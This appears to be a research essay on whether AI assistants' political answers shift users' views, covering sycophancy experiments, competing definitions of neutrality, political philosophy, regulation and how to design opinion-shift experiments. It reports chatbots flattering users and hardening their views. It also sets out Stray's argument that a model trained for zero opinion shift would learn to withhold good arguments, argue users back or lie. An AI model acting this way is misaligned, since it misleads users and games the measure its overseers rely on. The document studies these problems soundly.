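The order of the arguments may also shift readers' views, because one side's case has to come first. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades in other settings and found that sometimes the first case has the advantage and sometimes the last. The experiments with AI assistants described here didn't isolate the effect of order. Researchers could do so easily by giving half the readers the same two paragraphs in the opposite order.

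If assistants usually begin with the case in favour, which side gets the advantage would depend on how the user phrased the question. Asking whether the minimum wage should rise would help a different side than asking whether it should stay the same, so the effect might largely cancel out over many questions.

### Questions that assume an answer

A model can influence people in a conversation in ways that a single text can't. For example, if a user worries that a higher minimum wage would close small shops, the assistant might ask what support would help those shops adapt. The question is polite and contains no false statement, but it assumes that the wage will rise and turns the user's objection to the policy into a problem with how to carry it out.

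To look for both parts of this move, Frantzi and colleagues coded whether the model asked questions that presupposed a premise and whether it reframed the user's point by changing its meaning or supposed cause. Reframing appeared in 98% of the conversations, which shows that GPT-4o normally talks this way but leaves hardly any conversations without reframing for comparison. Reframing was also about equally common whichever side the model was defending, so its presence alone can't explain why opinions moved in one direction.

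The model asked questions that presupposed something more often when it defended "too far" than when it defended "not far enough", although "too far" moved people less. This is some reason to doubt that such questions are persuasive by themselves. Frantzi and colleagues see them as part of an evasive style that the model used when it had trouble defending its position. To find out whether the questions change minds, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a model that asks such questions or to one that doesn't.

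### The advantage of looking neutral

People may also accept an argument more readily because they think its source is impartial. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this at Leiden University with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control brings the benefits its supporters claim. Participants discussed the belief over three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

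Before the conversation, one group of participants saw a blank screen. A second group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the opposing party's side. A third read a stronger version of this warning, which also covered the possible political affiliations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a picture of him with a politician from that party. A fourth read about bias in general, with no political direction specified, and about AI companies' attempts to correct it.

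Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen but by only 0.86 after the strong warning:

reduction in persuasion = (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% range of 16% to 40%. The lighter warning reduced persuasion by 23%. With the strong warning, the share of participants who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that people who consider an assistant neutral leave some of its claims unchallenged.

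This implies that when a balanced answer shifts readers' views for some other reason, looking neutral can make the shift larger. If the warning weakened the effect of both paragraphs on the minimum wage by 28%, the push towards a rise would fall from 4 points to about 2.9 and the push against it from 1 point to about 0.7, so the net shift would fall from 3 points to about 2.2. If the two sides had equal effects, there would be no net shift, however neutral or biased the answer looked.

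This experiment doesn't show that 28% of an assistant's ordinary influence comes from looking neutral. The model was instructed to persuade, and it defended a view that experts largely share. The warning may also have done more than remove an impression of neutrality, because telling people that a source is against their party gives them a reason to resist it. People were persuaded less after either partisan warning than after the message about bias with no stated direction, so mentioning an opposing party mattered.

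The warning could even have reduced persuasion by more than 28%. All the participants at least moderately agreed with a mistaken belief at the start, and people chosen for high scores tend to score somewhat lower the next time, whatever happens in between. Every group had a conversation, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.20-point fall would have happened without one. If it was 0.20 points, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34%.

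The same answer can therefore have different effects depending on the assistant's reputation. Among the participants who saw the blank screen, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. If this belief makes Republicans more resistant to its answers, an answer that would otherwise have shifted both parties' views equally may shift mainly Democrats' views.

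### Agreeing with everyone

Sycophancy can polarize users without changing their average view. Suppose 500 supporters of a higher minimum wage start at 70 on the 100-point scale and 500 opponents start at 30. An assistant agrees with each of them, and each person's view becomes four points more extreme. The supporters are now at 74 and the opponents at 26. The average is still 50, so the net shift is zero, but the gap between the two groups has grown from 40 points to 48. The assistant is even-handed in the sense that it flatters both sides equally, but its individual answers aren't balanced.

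Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question a second group's, and gave it no such instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

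Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. An assistant that takes each user's side can therefore look neutral to everybody.

The third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tried to separate the effect of facts from the effect of validation. Some of the agreeing chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated the participant's view. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

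The models in these experiments were instructed to be sycophantic, so they may have been more sycophantic than models in ordinary use. Evidence from outside politics suggests that ordinary models are sycophantic enough to matter. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the sycophantic model in their experiment on personal conflicts endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. An unmodified model raised their confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

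An assistant may also become more agreeable as a conversation goes on. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 266 people and 50 controversial topics. Some participants debated with a chatbot, and others read a fixed statement. Participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbots' stated positions moved substantially towards the user's. This shift was larger when the chatbot had personal information about the user. A test that examines only the first reply would miss the shift.

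The voice study seems to contradict the experiments on extremity. Frantzi and colleagues classified 98.2% of the conversations without an assigned stance as sycophantic, and about 87% of those with one. Sycophancy was associated with a warmer experience and with feeling more persuaded, but not clearly with how far opinions moved.

This null result doesn't rule out an effect of sycophancy. Sycophancy wasn't randomly assigned, and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. The estimated association was −0.05 points with a standard error of 0.25, giving a 95% range of roughly −0.5 to 0.4, which includes effects as large as the whole 0.37-point shift in the conversations without an assigned stance. If sycophancy made people on both sides more extreme, their opposite shifts would largely cancel in an average that counts direction.

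Frantzi and colleagues tested for such hardening by checking whether the association between sycophancy and later opinions depended on where people started. If sycophancy hardens views, people near either end of the scale should move further towards that end after a sycophantic conversation. The estimated shift was slightly towards the middle and wasn't statistically significant, so this result is evidence against strong hardening, at least for this topic and model.

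The two studies probably disagree because they use "sycophancy" to mean different things. Frantzi and colleagues included conversations in which the model disagreed but softened its objections so much that it left the user's position largely unchallenged. Such a model can praise the user's insight and still give them arguments for the other side. The chatbots that made attitudes more extreme instead supplied facts that supported the user's existing view.

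Polite disagreement can also be hard to notice. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could tell whether a chatbot agreed with them, but they were less accurate when it disagreed. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone made its disagreement less obvious.

If opinions harden because of which facts an assistant chooses, making it less flattering won't be enough to prevent this. An assistant could stop complimenting users entirely and still give supporters of a higher minimum wage the studies that found no job losses, and opponents the studies that found some.

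## Deciding which effect would count as neutral

An assistant that gives each side the studies it already likes leaves the average opinion unchanged but moves the two sides further apart. Whether that effect is neutral depends on which of at least five plausible meanings of "neutral" is used, so the same answer can be neutral under one meaning but not another.

Suppose 1,000 people rate a higher minimum wage from 0 to 100 before and after reading an answer about it. Half start out opposed, averaging 30, and half start out in favour, averaging 70. Afterwards the opponents average 38 and the supporters 72. For simplicity, assume the control group's ratings stayed the same, so the answer caused all of the change.

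The opponents' average changes by *a* and the supporters' average by *b*, where movement towards a higher wage is positive. Here *a* = 8 and *b* = 2.

| Standard | Condition | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | every user's change = 0 | the averages moved by 8 and 2, so some users changed | fails |
| Zero net shift | (*a* + *b*) / 2 = 0 | (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 | fails |
| Equal convergence | *a* = −*b*, with *a* not below 0 | 8 is not equal to −2 | fails |
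| No wider gap | gap afterwards ≤ gap before | 72 − 38 = 34, down from 70 − 30 = 40 | passes |
| Reference | size of net shift ≤ size of the reference source's net shift | 5, against whatever the source causes | depends on the source |

The answer fails equal convergence because the two groups moved by different amounts and the supporters moved away from the opponents. The gap narrowed only because the opponents moved further in the same direction. A company could announce that its assistant brought the two sides six points closer together, a critic could reply that it pushed the public five points towards a higher wage, and both would be right. Readers of such a claim need to know how much each group changed, from which they can work out the other figures.

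An assistant that changes nobody's mind passes all five standards. Among assistants that do change minds, equal convergence is the most demanding standard based on the two groups' averages. With groups of equal size, it guarantees both a zero net shift and a gap that doesn't grow. Meeting only one of those conditions isn't enough for equal convergence. The flattering assistant described earlier had a net shift of zero but widened the gap from 40 points to 48. An answer that moved every reader to 90 would close the gap and so pass the no-wider-gap standard, even though it would convert the entire opposing group.

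With groups of unequal size, even equal convergence and zero net shift can conflict. If there are 700 opponents and 300 supporters, and each group moves five points towards the other, the average still rises:

net shift = (700 × 5 − 300 × 5) / 1,000 = 2 points

Zero net shift gives every person the same weight, while equal convergence gives every side the same weight regardless of its size. Someone worried about an election would probably prefer zero net shift, because each voter has one vote, though someone mediating a dispute might prefer equal convergence.

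Equal convergence can also be impossible when there are more than two groups. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) illustrates this with a state that supplies some measurable good. If one citizen wants −4 units and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is five units from each. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Undecided readers who start at 50 on the minimum wage cause a similar problem. Opponents and supporters can each move five points towards the middle, but undecided readers can't move five points without moving towards one side. The middle isn't neutral anyway because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, moderate views are a political position too.

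The reference standard can't be applied until someone picks the source, which might be an encyclopedia article or a deliberative poll. The assistant's answer passes if the source moves similar people by six points, but fails if it moves them by two. The simple version in the table compares only the sizes of the shifts, so an article that moved readers six points *against* a rise would let the assistant's five points in favour pass, although the two shifts are eleven points apart. A better version would take direction into account and require the two shifts to differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance.

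Choosing among these standards resembles a choice in political philosophy about whether a neutral state needs neutral reasons for its laws or must ensure that they have equal impact. According to *Neutrality, Political*, the answer must reflect the deeper values that justify neutrality. The same seems true for assistants. If the worry is that one company could tilt an election, zero net shift is the closest fit. If the worry is that citizens are drifting apart, the gap between their views matters more. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the purpose of neutrality to be legitimacy and trust on both sides. None of the five standards measures trust, so they look at whether opposing sides approve of an answer.

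Another option is to keep all the standards. Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* that developers should keep using conflicting measures of the same ideal, because each captures what some group means by it and models tend to exploit any score that becomes their only target. This is good advice for reporting, and following it takes little extra work, since a single experiment with a reference group yields almost everything in the table. The exception is the no-change standard, because group averages can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. But a developer who reports five results still has to decide which failure would stop a release.

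### What training for zero effect would produce

The no-change standard looks like the safest of the five. Nobody could accuse an assistant of swaying voters if it never altered anyone's views.

Stray describes how a developer might build one. The developer would repeatedly rerun the experiment in which voters talked to chatbots about Biden and Trump, varying the model's parameters and using the shift in voting intentions as feedback, much as RLHF uses people's ratings of helpfulness.

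Stray objects that such a model would resist good reasons for changing one's mind along with bad ones, because the feedback records how far people moved but not why. Suppose a voter learns during a conversation that her candidate has dropped the policy she cares about most, and she begins to reconsider. That is a good reason to change her mind, but it lowers the model's score as much as if a false rumour had swayed her. The model would do better if it left out the news, argued her back to her old position, or lied. Stray compares this with other systems that are supposed to change people. A music recommender should help listeners develop their tastes, and a news assistant that could never alter anyone's view would be broken.

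He traces the problem to an older one in robotics. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues discussed how to stop a robot from causing unwanted side effects, such as knocking over a vase while carrying a box across a room. A naive solution is to penalise the distance between the room's present state and its initial state, written d(sᵢ, s₀). But this penalty rises no matter who causes the change, so if a person moves a chair, the robot can lower its penalty by putting the chair back.

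Amodei and colleagues also considered fixing this by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. For an assistant, the control group provides that comparison. Suppose a news story about low pay moves the control group from 50 to 52. A penalty for any change since the start would give the model an incentive to counteract the news by pushing its users back down to 50. A penalty for its net shift would not, because the model would do best if its users also finished at 52.

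That repair fixes only half of the problem. A good argument that the control group never saw will still produce a net shift, so the model will score better if it omits the argument.

Zero net shift is also a weak training target because opposite movements cancel. In the answer where the case for a rise moves readers up by 6 points and the case against moves them back by 3, a model could bring the total to zero by finding a better argument against, which would be welcome. It could also get the same score by cutting the stronger case in half or adding a false claim to the weaker one. Equal convergence and the no-wider-gap standard have the same defect, since a model could tell each side whatever draws it towards the other. Stray's objection therefore defeats the no-change standard and also counts against training a model on any of these results alone.

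This objection has much less force against measuring the shift, which can be a useful warning sign even though it would be a terrible thing to minimise. Stray, who judges a shift by its cause, contrasts what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called "the unforced force of the better argument" with persuasion that works by omitting key information or perspectives. Telling these apart requires examining both the answer and how it changed people's views. A company whose assistant answers questions on thousands of political topics can't examine every answer that closely, but measured shifts would help it decide which ones to examine.

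However, choosing models by a measurement can have a similar effect to training on it. If a developer tests twenty candidate models for each release and always picks the one that shifts users' views least, then over several releases it is selecting for zero effect, even without training for it. This favors models that withhold good arguments. A safer procedure would send an answer to reviewers if it shifts views by more than some threshold, and let them approve it unchanged if its arguments are accurate and fairly chosen.

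The no-wider-gap standard lets people change their minds by any amount as long as the sides don't move further apart. A good argument that reaches everyone therefore needn't cause a failure, though it may if one side finds it more convincing. The reference standard allows only as much movement as the chosen source causes, so Stray's objection applies when the assistant is better than the source. If an encyclopedia article omits an important study that the assistant includes, the assistant's readers may move further than the article's readers for a good reason, and the answer would still fail. This is another reason to review failures before acting on them.

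### Rawls, Raz and the neutral state

Long before chatbots existed, philosophers argued about whether a state's effects could be neutral. They asked whether a government could be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, such as a devout life or an adventurous one.

John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) distinguishes between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. A state with neutrality of effect would do nothing to make citizens more likely to adopt one outlook than another, unless it also compensated for the effect. Rawls considered this impracticable because even a just constitution will influence which outlooks gain followers over the generations. He thought it futile to try to counteract that influence or even to find out how deep it goes. Dai and Xiao give education as an example, because schools inevitably tilt the social climate.

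Patten argues in *Liberal Neutrality* that if neutrality means equal effects, almost no policy is neutral, including those liberals care about most. Under free speech and free association, boring and unpopular ways of life are less likely to survive than in a society where people couldn't leave them. Liberals don't consider this a defect, and they don't compensate people who follow those ways of life. So they can't really believe that the state has a general duty to be neutral in its effects.

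Most answers that tell people something new about a disputed policy probably shift some group's views a little, and a large enough experiment will detect the shift. If "neutral" meant a shift of exactly zero, the main way to pass would be to say nothing informative. An effect standard therefore needs a margin of tolerance.

Rawls's reason for giving up on neutrality of effect has less force here, because it concerned the basic institutions of a whole society, while experiments can measure the effect of a single answer. This advantage might not last, because if assistants became the main way that everyone learned about politics, no unaffected people would be left to serve as a control group. The effect of having assistants at all would then be as hard to establish as the effect of having schools, although experiments could still compare one answer with another.

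Patten's alternative is *neutrality of treatment*, under which the state equalises what it puts in and accepts the results. A philanthropist with two worthy projects could reasonably give both the same sum, or give each whatever would make them equally successful. In another example, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. If softball has many players and cricket has too few for a game, only the softball players can use the field, but the authority has still treated the two groups equally.

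Content neutrality is the counterpart of this for an assistant. Two paragraphs of equal quality are equal inputs, and what readers already know is like the number of cricketers, a fact about the audience that the writer didn't create. But Patten adds that there must be some way to measure the inputs that doesn't amount to measuring the results. This is easy with money but hard with arguments, because somebody has to decide whether two paragraphs are equally strong. If "strong" means "moves readers a long way", content neutrality becomes effect neutrality. A judge can avoid this only by using other criteria, such as the quality of the evidence, or whether each side's advocates would accept the paragraph as their case.

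Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), defined neutrality by both effects and intentions. In the passages Iwasa quotes, a person is neutral between two parties only if he can affect their fortunes, helps or hinders them equally, and does so because the effect is equal. Raz called it "by-product neutrality" when the effects are equal for some unrelated reason. An experiment on readers' opinions can establish at most this weaker kind of neutrality.

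Fisher and colleagues cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" to argue that developers should approximate neutrality even though they can't achieve it. Iwasa reads the same book as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good. These two uses of Raz concern different things. A person can clearly be more or less neutral in a particular conflict, but Raz doubted that a state could be when the conflict is about how to live, because, as he put it, the whole of life is involved. A question about the minimum wage is a much smaller matter. It is reasonable to speak of degrees of neutrality for a single answer, and a net shift of one point is a smaller departure than a net shift of five. It would be a stretch to cite Raz to support the idea of an assistant that is approximately neutral about politics as a whole.

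Raz also discussed the objection that neutrality depends on a baseline, which anyone designing a test will face. His example was Uruguay, which had no ties with either Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied both countries with some commodity, but only one of them was short of it. Did Uruguay hinder that country by not helping? Iwasa concludes that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral, so neutrality is an illusion. The passage he quotes doesn't clearly support this, since it ends with Raz observing that, on the common understanding, Uruguay would have broken its neutrality if it had started sending useful supplies during the war. In that case, people agree that the baseline is how things stood when the fighting began.

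Researchers have no agreed baseline for judging whether an assistant's effect on users' views is neutral. They set one when they choose a control group and a reference source, so two competent teams that choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant.

The problem remains when an assistant refuses to answer. Iwasa retells a story from the philosopher Alan Montefiore about a father whose two children each ask for his support in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, and the younger one may find this a strange sort of neutrality. Similarly, suppose business groups have spent months advertising against a higher minimum wage and the assistant declines to discuss the subject. Its users would show no net shift in their views compared with people who got no answer, but the refusal would leave the advertisers' advantage unchanged.

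### Why effects matter anyway

These arguments count against a duty to have no effect on users' views, but they don't show that developers can ignore the effects their assistants have. Judging developers only by their aims would be too lenient.

In Patten's example of an established church, legislators give one religion official status because they expect citizens to trust the state more if it is associated with the majority's faith. They take no view on whether the religion is true and aren't trying to promote it, so the policy would count as neutral under a test of aims, even though most people would say that an official church is plainly not neutral. Similarly, a company might choose the version of its assistant that users rate highest, and that version might happen to move them towards one party. The other party would have a reasonable complaint even though nobody at the company wanted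 that effect.

Patten treats neutrality as an important consideration that others can sometimes outweigh. It seems best to treat a measured shift in users' views the same way, so that it counts against an answer until somebody can point to a good reason for it, such as an accurate and relevant fact that users hadn't known. Unlike a strict ban, this approach allows shifts that have a good reason, but somebody still has to give that reason, which wouldn't be necessary if shifts didn't count at all.

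The number of people who use a single assistant makes this more pressing, mainly because the assistant may lean the same way with all of them. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as expecting one AI assistant to reach more than a billion people in 2025.

Suppose voters get their political information from 1,000 acquaintances with equally large audiences, and each acquaintance shifts their audience's views by about three points in a random direction, independently of the others. Most of these shifts cancel, so average opinion typically moves by about 3 / √1,000, or 0.1 points. If the same voters all consult one assistant that shifts views three points in one direction, average opinion moves by the full three points. The real difference is smaller because acquaintances aren't independent, and neither are newspapers. But an assistant's lean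 can still matter when everyone is exposed to it, even if it is small enough for any single user to overlook.

Fisher and colleagues list variety among AI systems as one way to approximate neutrality. Variety would help if assistants leaned in different directions and users were spread among them. In the experiment with Biden and Trump, however, Claude, Llama and GPT-4 all moved people towards the same candidate, so their effects would not cancel out.

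It's easy to exaggerate the consequences for an election. Stray notes that the effect in that experiment, up to two percentage points, was wider than Trump's margin in the 2024 popular vote. He is imagining a world in which everyone gets their news through AI. A transfer of two points from one candidate to the other would change the margin by four. If only the 8% of adults in Pew's survey were affected, the change would be much smaller:

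change in margin = 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 points

Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that a one-point shift in leaning, measured minutes after a conversation, becomes a one-point shift in votes. A shift of a third of a point would decide only a few elections, but the shift would be larger if more voters used assistants in this way.

### What existing rules require

In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It covers the language models that federal agencies buy and leaves companies free to sell other versions to the public. Stray and colleagues describe it more broadly, as having mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for all government contractors.

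The order sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. It also says developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

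The order's part about responses is a content standard, and its part about what developers intentionally encode is an aim standard. Neither covers what users come to believe. An answer on the minimum wage that is accurate, treats both sides fairly and comes from a developer with no political purpose would satisfy the order, even if it shifted every reader's views by five points.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on how agencies should put these principles into contracts. The guidance relies heavily on company documentation, such as acceptable-use policies and model descriptions, and on a channel for users to report output that breaches the principles. It doesn't require companies to test whether their models shift users' opinions.

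The European Union's AI Act looks more like an effect standard, because Article 5 prohibits certain systems that have the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Taken alone, those words might seem to cover any assistant that changes how people vote. But the ban on manipulation in Article 5 applies only when several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
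- Their objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Because Article 5 includes the word "effect", a company can't defend itself simply by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. But the article still applies only to certain techniques, and the word "purposefully" makes intent relevant for manipulation and deception. An ordinary balanced answer uses none of these techniques, and it gives people more to base a decision on rather than impairing their ability to make one. Article 5 therefore doesn't cover it, whatever the net shift in users' views.

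The chatbots that discussed Biden and Trump come closer, because they were secretly instructed to share opinions. A company that gave its public assistant such an instruction would at least have to explain why the technique wasn't deceptive. A regulator would still need to show that the technique impaired people's ability to decide and was likely to cause significant harm. It isn't obvious that a vote for one mainstream candidate over another counts as harm.

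A case like that would also need the kind of evidence that opinion experiments provide, because whether people took a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" depends on what would have happened without the system. A control group can show how many more people across a population chose one way after using the assistant, but it can't identify which of them would have chosen differently.

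## Measuring the effect: design, sample size and common errors

A randomized experiment can help a team learn whether an assistant's default answers on, say, the minimum wage shift its users' views. But what the result means depends mostly on choices the team makes before anyone takes part.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Its aim was to compare the shifts in participants' views with those in deliberative polls, but most of the design would suit any test of effect neutrality.

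### Choosing the questions and the model

The team begins by listing several issues, because even ten thousand conversations about the minimum wage wouldn't show how an assistant affects views on guns. If the team picks the issues by hunch, it could easily end up with the ones where it expects a lean, so it would be better to draw them at random from the political questions users ask.

Each issue needs an outcome question that leaves people room to move in either direction, which usually means a scale with many points. Wording matters too, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. To guard against this, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues gave a random half of their participants a negated version of each statement (*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, 2026). The questions also have to match the team's chosen standard of neutrality,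 so a test of election effects should include questions about turnout as well as candidates.

The team should also record the exact model version, whether memory and web search were on, and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Hewitt and colleagues kept theirs very short. In the policy conversations, the only instruction was not to disclose the model's name or company, so that people's attitudes to particular brands wouldn't affect the result.

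Hiding the assistant's name from participants is a sensible precaution, given that DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. But real users know which assistant they are using, and a study that leaves the name visible measures the effect of the product's reputation as well as its words.

The opening message can matter as much as the settings. Hewitt and colleagues gave participants an editable one, which told the model that the user was taking a survey and wanted a discussion partner to help explore their own views. A model may well respond to this with more questions and fewer arguments than it would to "Should the minimum wage rise?", so the results apply most directly to people who begin in the same way. Answers can also vary with a user's history, which a fresh account doesn't have.

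### What the control group does

The net shift is always a difference from a control group, so its meaning changes with what that group does.

| Activity of the control group | What the difference measures | Other influences it still includes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between the two surveys | The whole effect of the conversation | Thinking about the issue; talking to a chatbot at all |
| A conversation with the assistant about another subject | The effect of discussing this issue with it | Thinking about the issue |
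| Stating their own views on the issue | What the assistant adds to people's own reflection | Talking to a chatbot at all |
| Reading a reference source | How the assistant's effect differs from the source's | Any lean in the source |

Hewitt and colleagues had a quarter of their participants chat with the assistant about travel, because half of the study's topics concerned rules for chatbots, and simply using a chatbot could change people's views on those. They also told the model to stick to travel, in case curious participants steered the chat back to the policy questions they had just answered. The persuasion experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a similar control, with an AI that discussed a non-political topic.

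Hewitt and colleagues also conclude that their results don't come from people thinking about the issue independently. Comparison with the travel group can't establish this, because its members spent the time thinking about holidays. If thinking alone about the minimum wage for ten minutes makes people favour a rise more, the same shift would appear after the policy conversations but not after the travel ones.

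Frantzi and colleagues dealt with this problem better by collecting spoken statements from their control group. This is probably the most useful comparison for testing a claim that an assistant favours a side, since a drift that people produce by themselves is hardly an effect of the assistant. Comparing the assistant with a reference source is more useful for predicting what happens when people switch from that source to a chatbot. A team that has the resources for three groups should include both comparisons.

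### Before, after and weeks later

Asking people for their views before they use the assistant makes the estimate of its effect much more precise, but it can reveal the purpose of the study or make people repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Asking these questions a few days earlier, mixed with questions on other subjects, should reduce both problems.

The team then preregisters the study. Its plan should name the main outcome, the rules for excluding people and the size of shift that would count as a failure. This matters because an experiment on many issues offers many chances to find something. If a team tests 20 issues separately at the 5% level, and the assistant moves nobody on any of them, the chance of at least one apparent shift is still high (treating the tests as independent):

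1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Hewitt and colleagues preregistered their main comparison, listed their analysis of the spread of opinions as exploratory, and said they hadn't planned their analysis of the gap between the parties. Readers can then give the unplanned result less weight.

The analysis should keep people in their assigned groups, even if they abandoned the conversation. If the team drops people who quit because they disliked the assistant's arguments, those who remain will tend to be the ones the assistant persuaded.

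Finally, the team asks both groups the outcome questions again some weeks later. The follow-up needs its own sample-size calculation, because most of any shift may have faded by then.

### How many people the experiment needs

Two conventions set the size of most experiments. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no shift. Having 80% power means that if the shift is real and as large as expected, the experiment will detect it four times in five. With two equal groups, the formula is:

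people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect d = 0.14, roughly the shift in the feminism conversations without an assigned stance, the team needs:

2 × 7.84 / 0.0196 = 800 people per group

Most of the variation in people's final answers comes from the views they brought with them, and the team can remove much of it by adjusting for the earlier answers. If *r* is the correlation between earlier and later views, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.8:

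800 × (1 − 0.8²) = 288 people per group

In their control group, Frantzi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between people's earlier and later answers, which would reduce the number needed to about 93. That correlation is too high to assume when planning most studies, because these people answered twice in one sitting. But it explains how an experiment with about 150 people per group could detect such a small shift. Without the earlier answers, an experiment of that size would have missed the shift about three times in four.

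Because *d* is squared in the formula, the required sample grows quickly as the effect shrinks. If a third of the shift remains at the follow-up, detecting it takes nine times as many people, or 7,200 per group before adjustment. Views measured weeks apart also correlate less closely, so the adjustment reduces the required sample by less.

Testing whether an answer moves one party more than the other is also harder than testing whether it moves people overall. Each party makes up only half of the sample, and the comparison combines the uncertainty of two estimates. Detecting a difference of 0.14 between the parties' shifts therefore takes about 3,200 people per group, four times as many as detecting an overall shift of that size. A study just large enough to detect the net shift will usually be too small to measure polarization well.

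### Showing that there is no shift

Suppose a company tests its assistant with 150 people per group, makes no adjustment and finds a shift of d = 0.02, which isn't statistically significant. The company couldn't justifiably announce that the assistant doesn't influence users, because the 95% range for the true shift runs from about −0.21 to 0.25, which easily includes the shift on feminism. The experiment would probably have found no significant shift even if there had been one worth worrying about.

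An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin, the largest shift it is willing to call neutral. It then tests each direction separately to see whether the data rule out a true shift larger than the margin. The answer passes only if the data rule out both, which amounts to checking that the 90% range for the shift lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

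If the true shift is exactly zero, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

people per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

The 1.645 is the threshold for a 5% test in one direction. The 1.282 replaces 0.84 because the 20% risk of failure is now divided between two tests. With a margin of 0.05:

2 × 8.567 / 0.0025 = 6,854

With a margin of 0.05 standard deviations, or 1.25 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a study needs about 6,900 people in each group. Adjusting for participants' earlier views reduces this to about 2,500 if those views correlate with their later views at *r* = 0.8.

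Few real answers will have an effect of exactly zero. If the true shift is d = 0.02, which is well inside the margin, the number of people needed per group for the same chance of passing doubles to about 13,700 before adjustment. A company could test far fewer people by choosing a wide margin. With a margin of 0.3, 190 people per group would be enough, but an assistant with twice the measured effect on views of feminism could pass. The preregistered plan should therefore state the margin and justify it.

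### Errors that a larger sample won't fix

Even a very precise experiment measures the wrong thing if it reports how much people changed without regard to direction. People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, even when nothing happens in between. If half of the participants drift up five points and half drift down five, the average absolute change is five points, but the net shift is zero.

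In their text, Hewitt and colleagues report average individual changes of 0.94 points on US political questions and 1.30 on AI policy, on a scale from 0 to 10. These figures cover only the people who discussed policy, although a chart compares the models with the control group. Some of the change must be ordinary survey noise. The control group in the feminism experiment suggests how much, since its correlation of 0.94 implies an average absolute change of roughly 0.7 points on a scale of the same length, without any conversation with an AI. The amount of noise will vary between questions, so a reader needs the control group's figure for these questions before treating the 0.94-point change as influence.

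The opposite mistake is to report only the average and miss how differently people responded. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their view after every message from a version of GPT-5 instructed to persuade them. About half barely changed their view. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then partly drifted back, so a single average describes neither group well.

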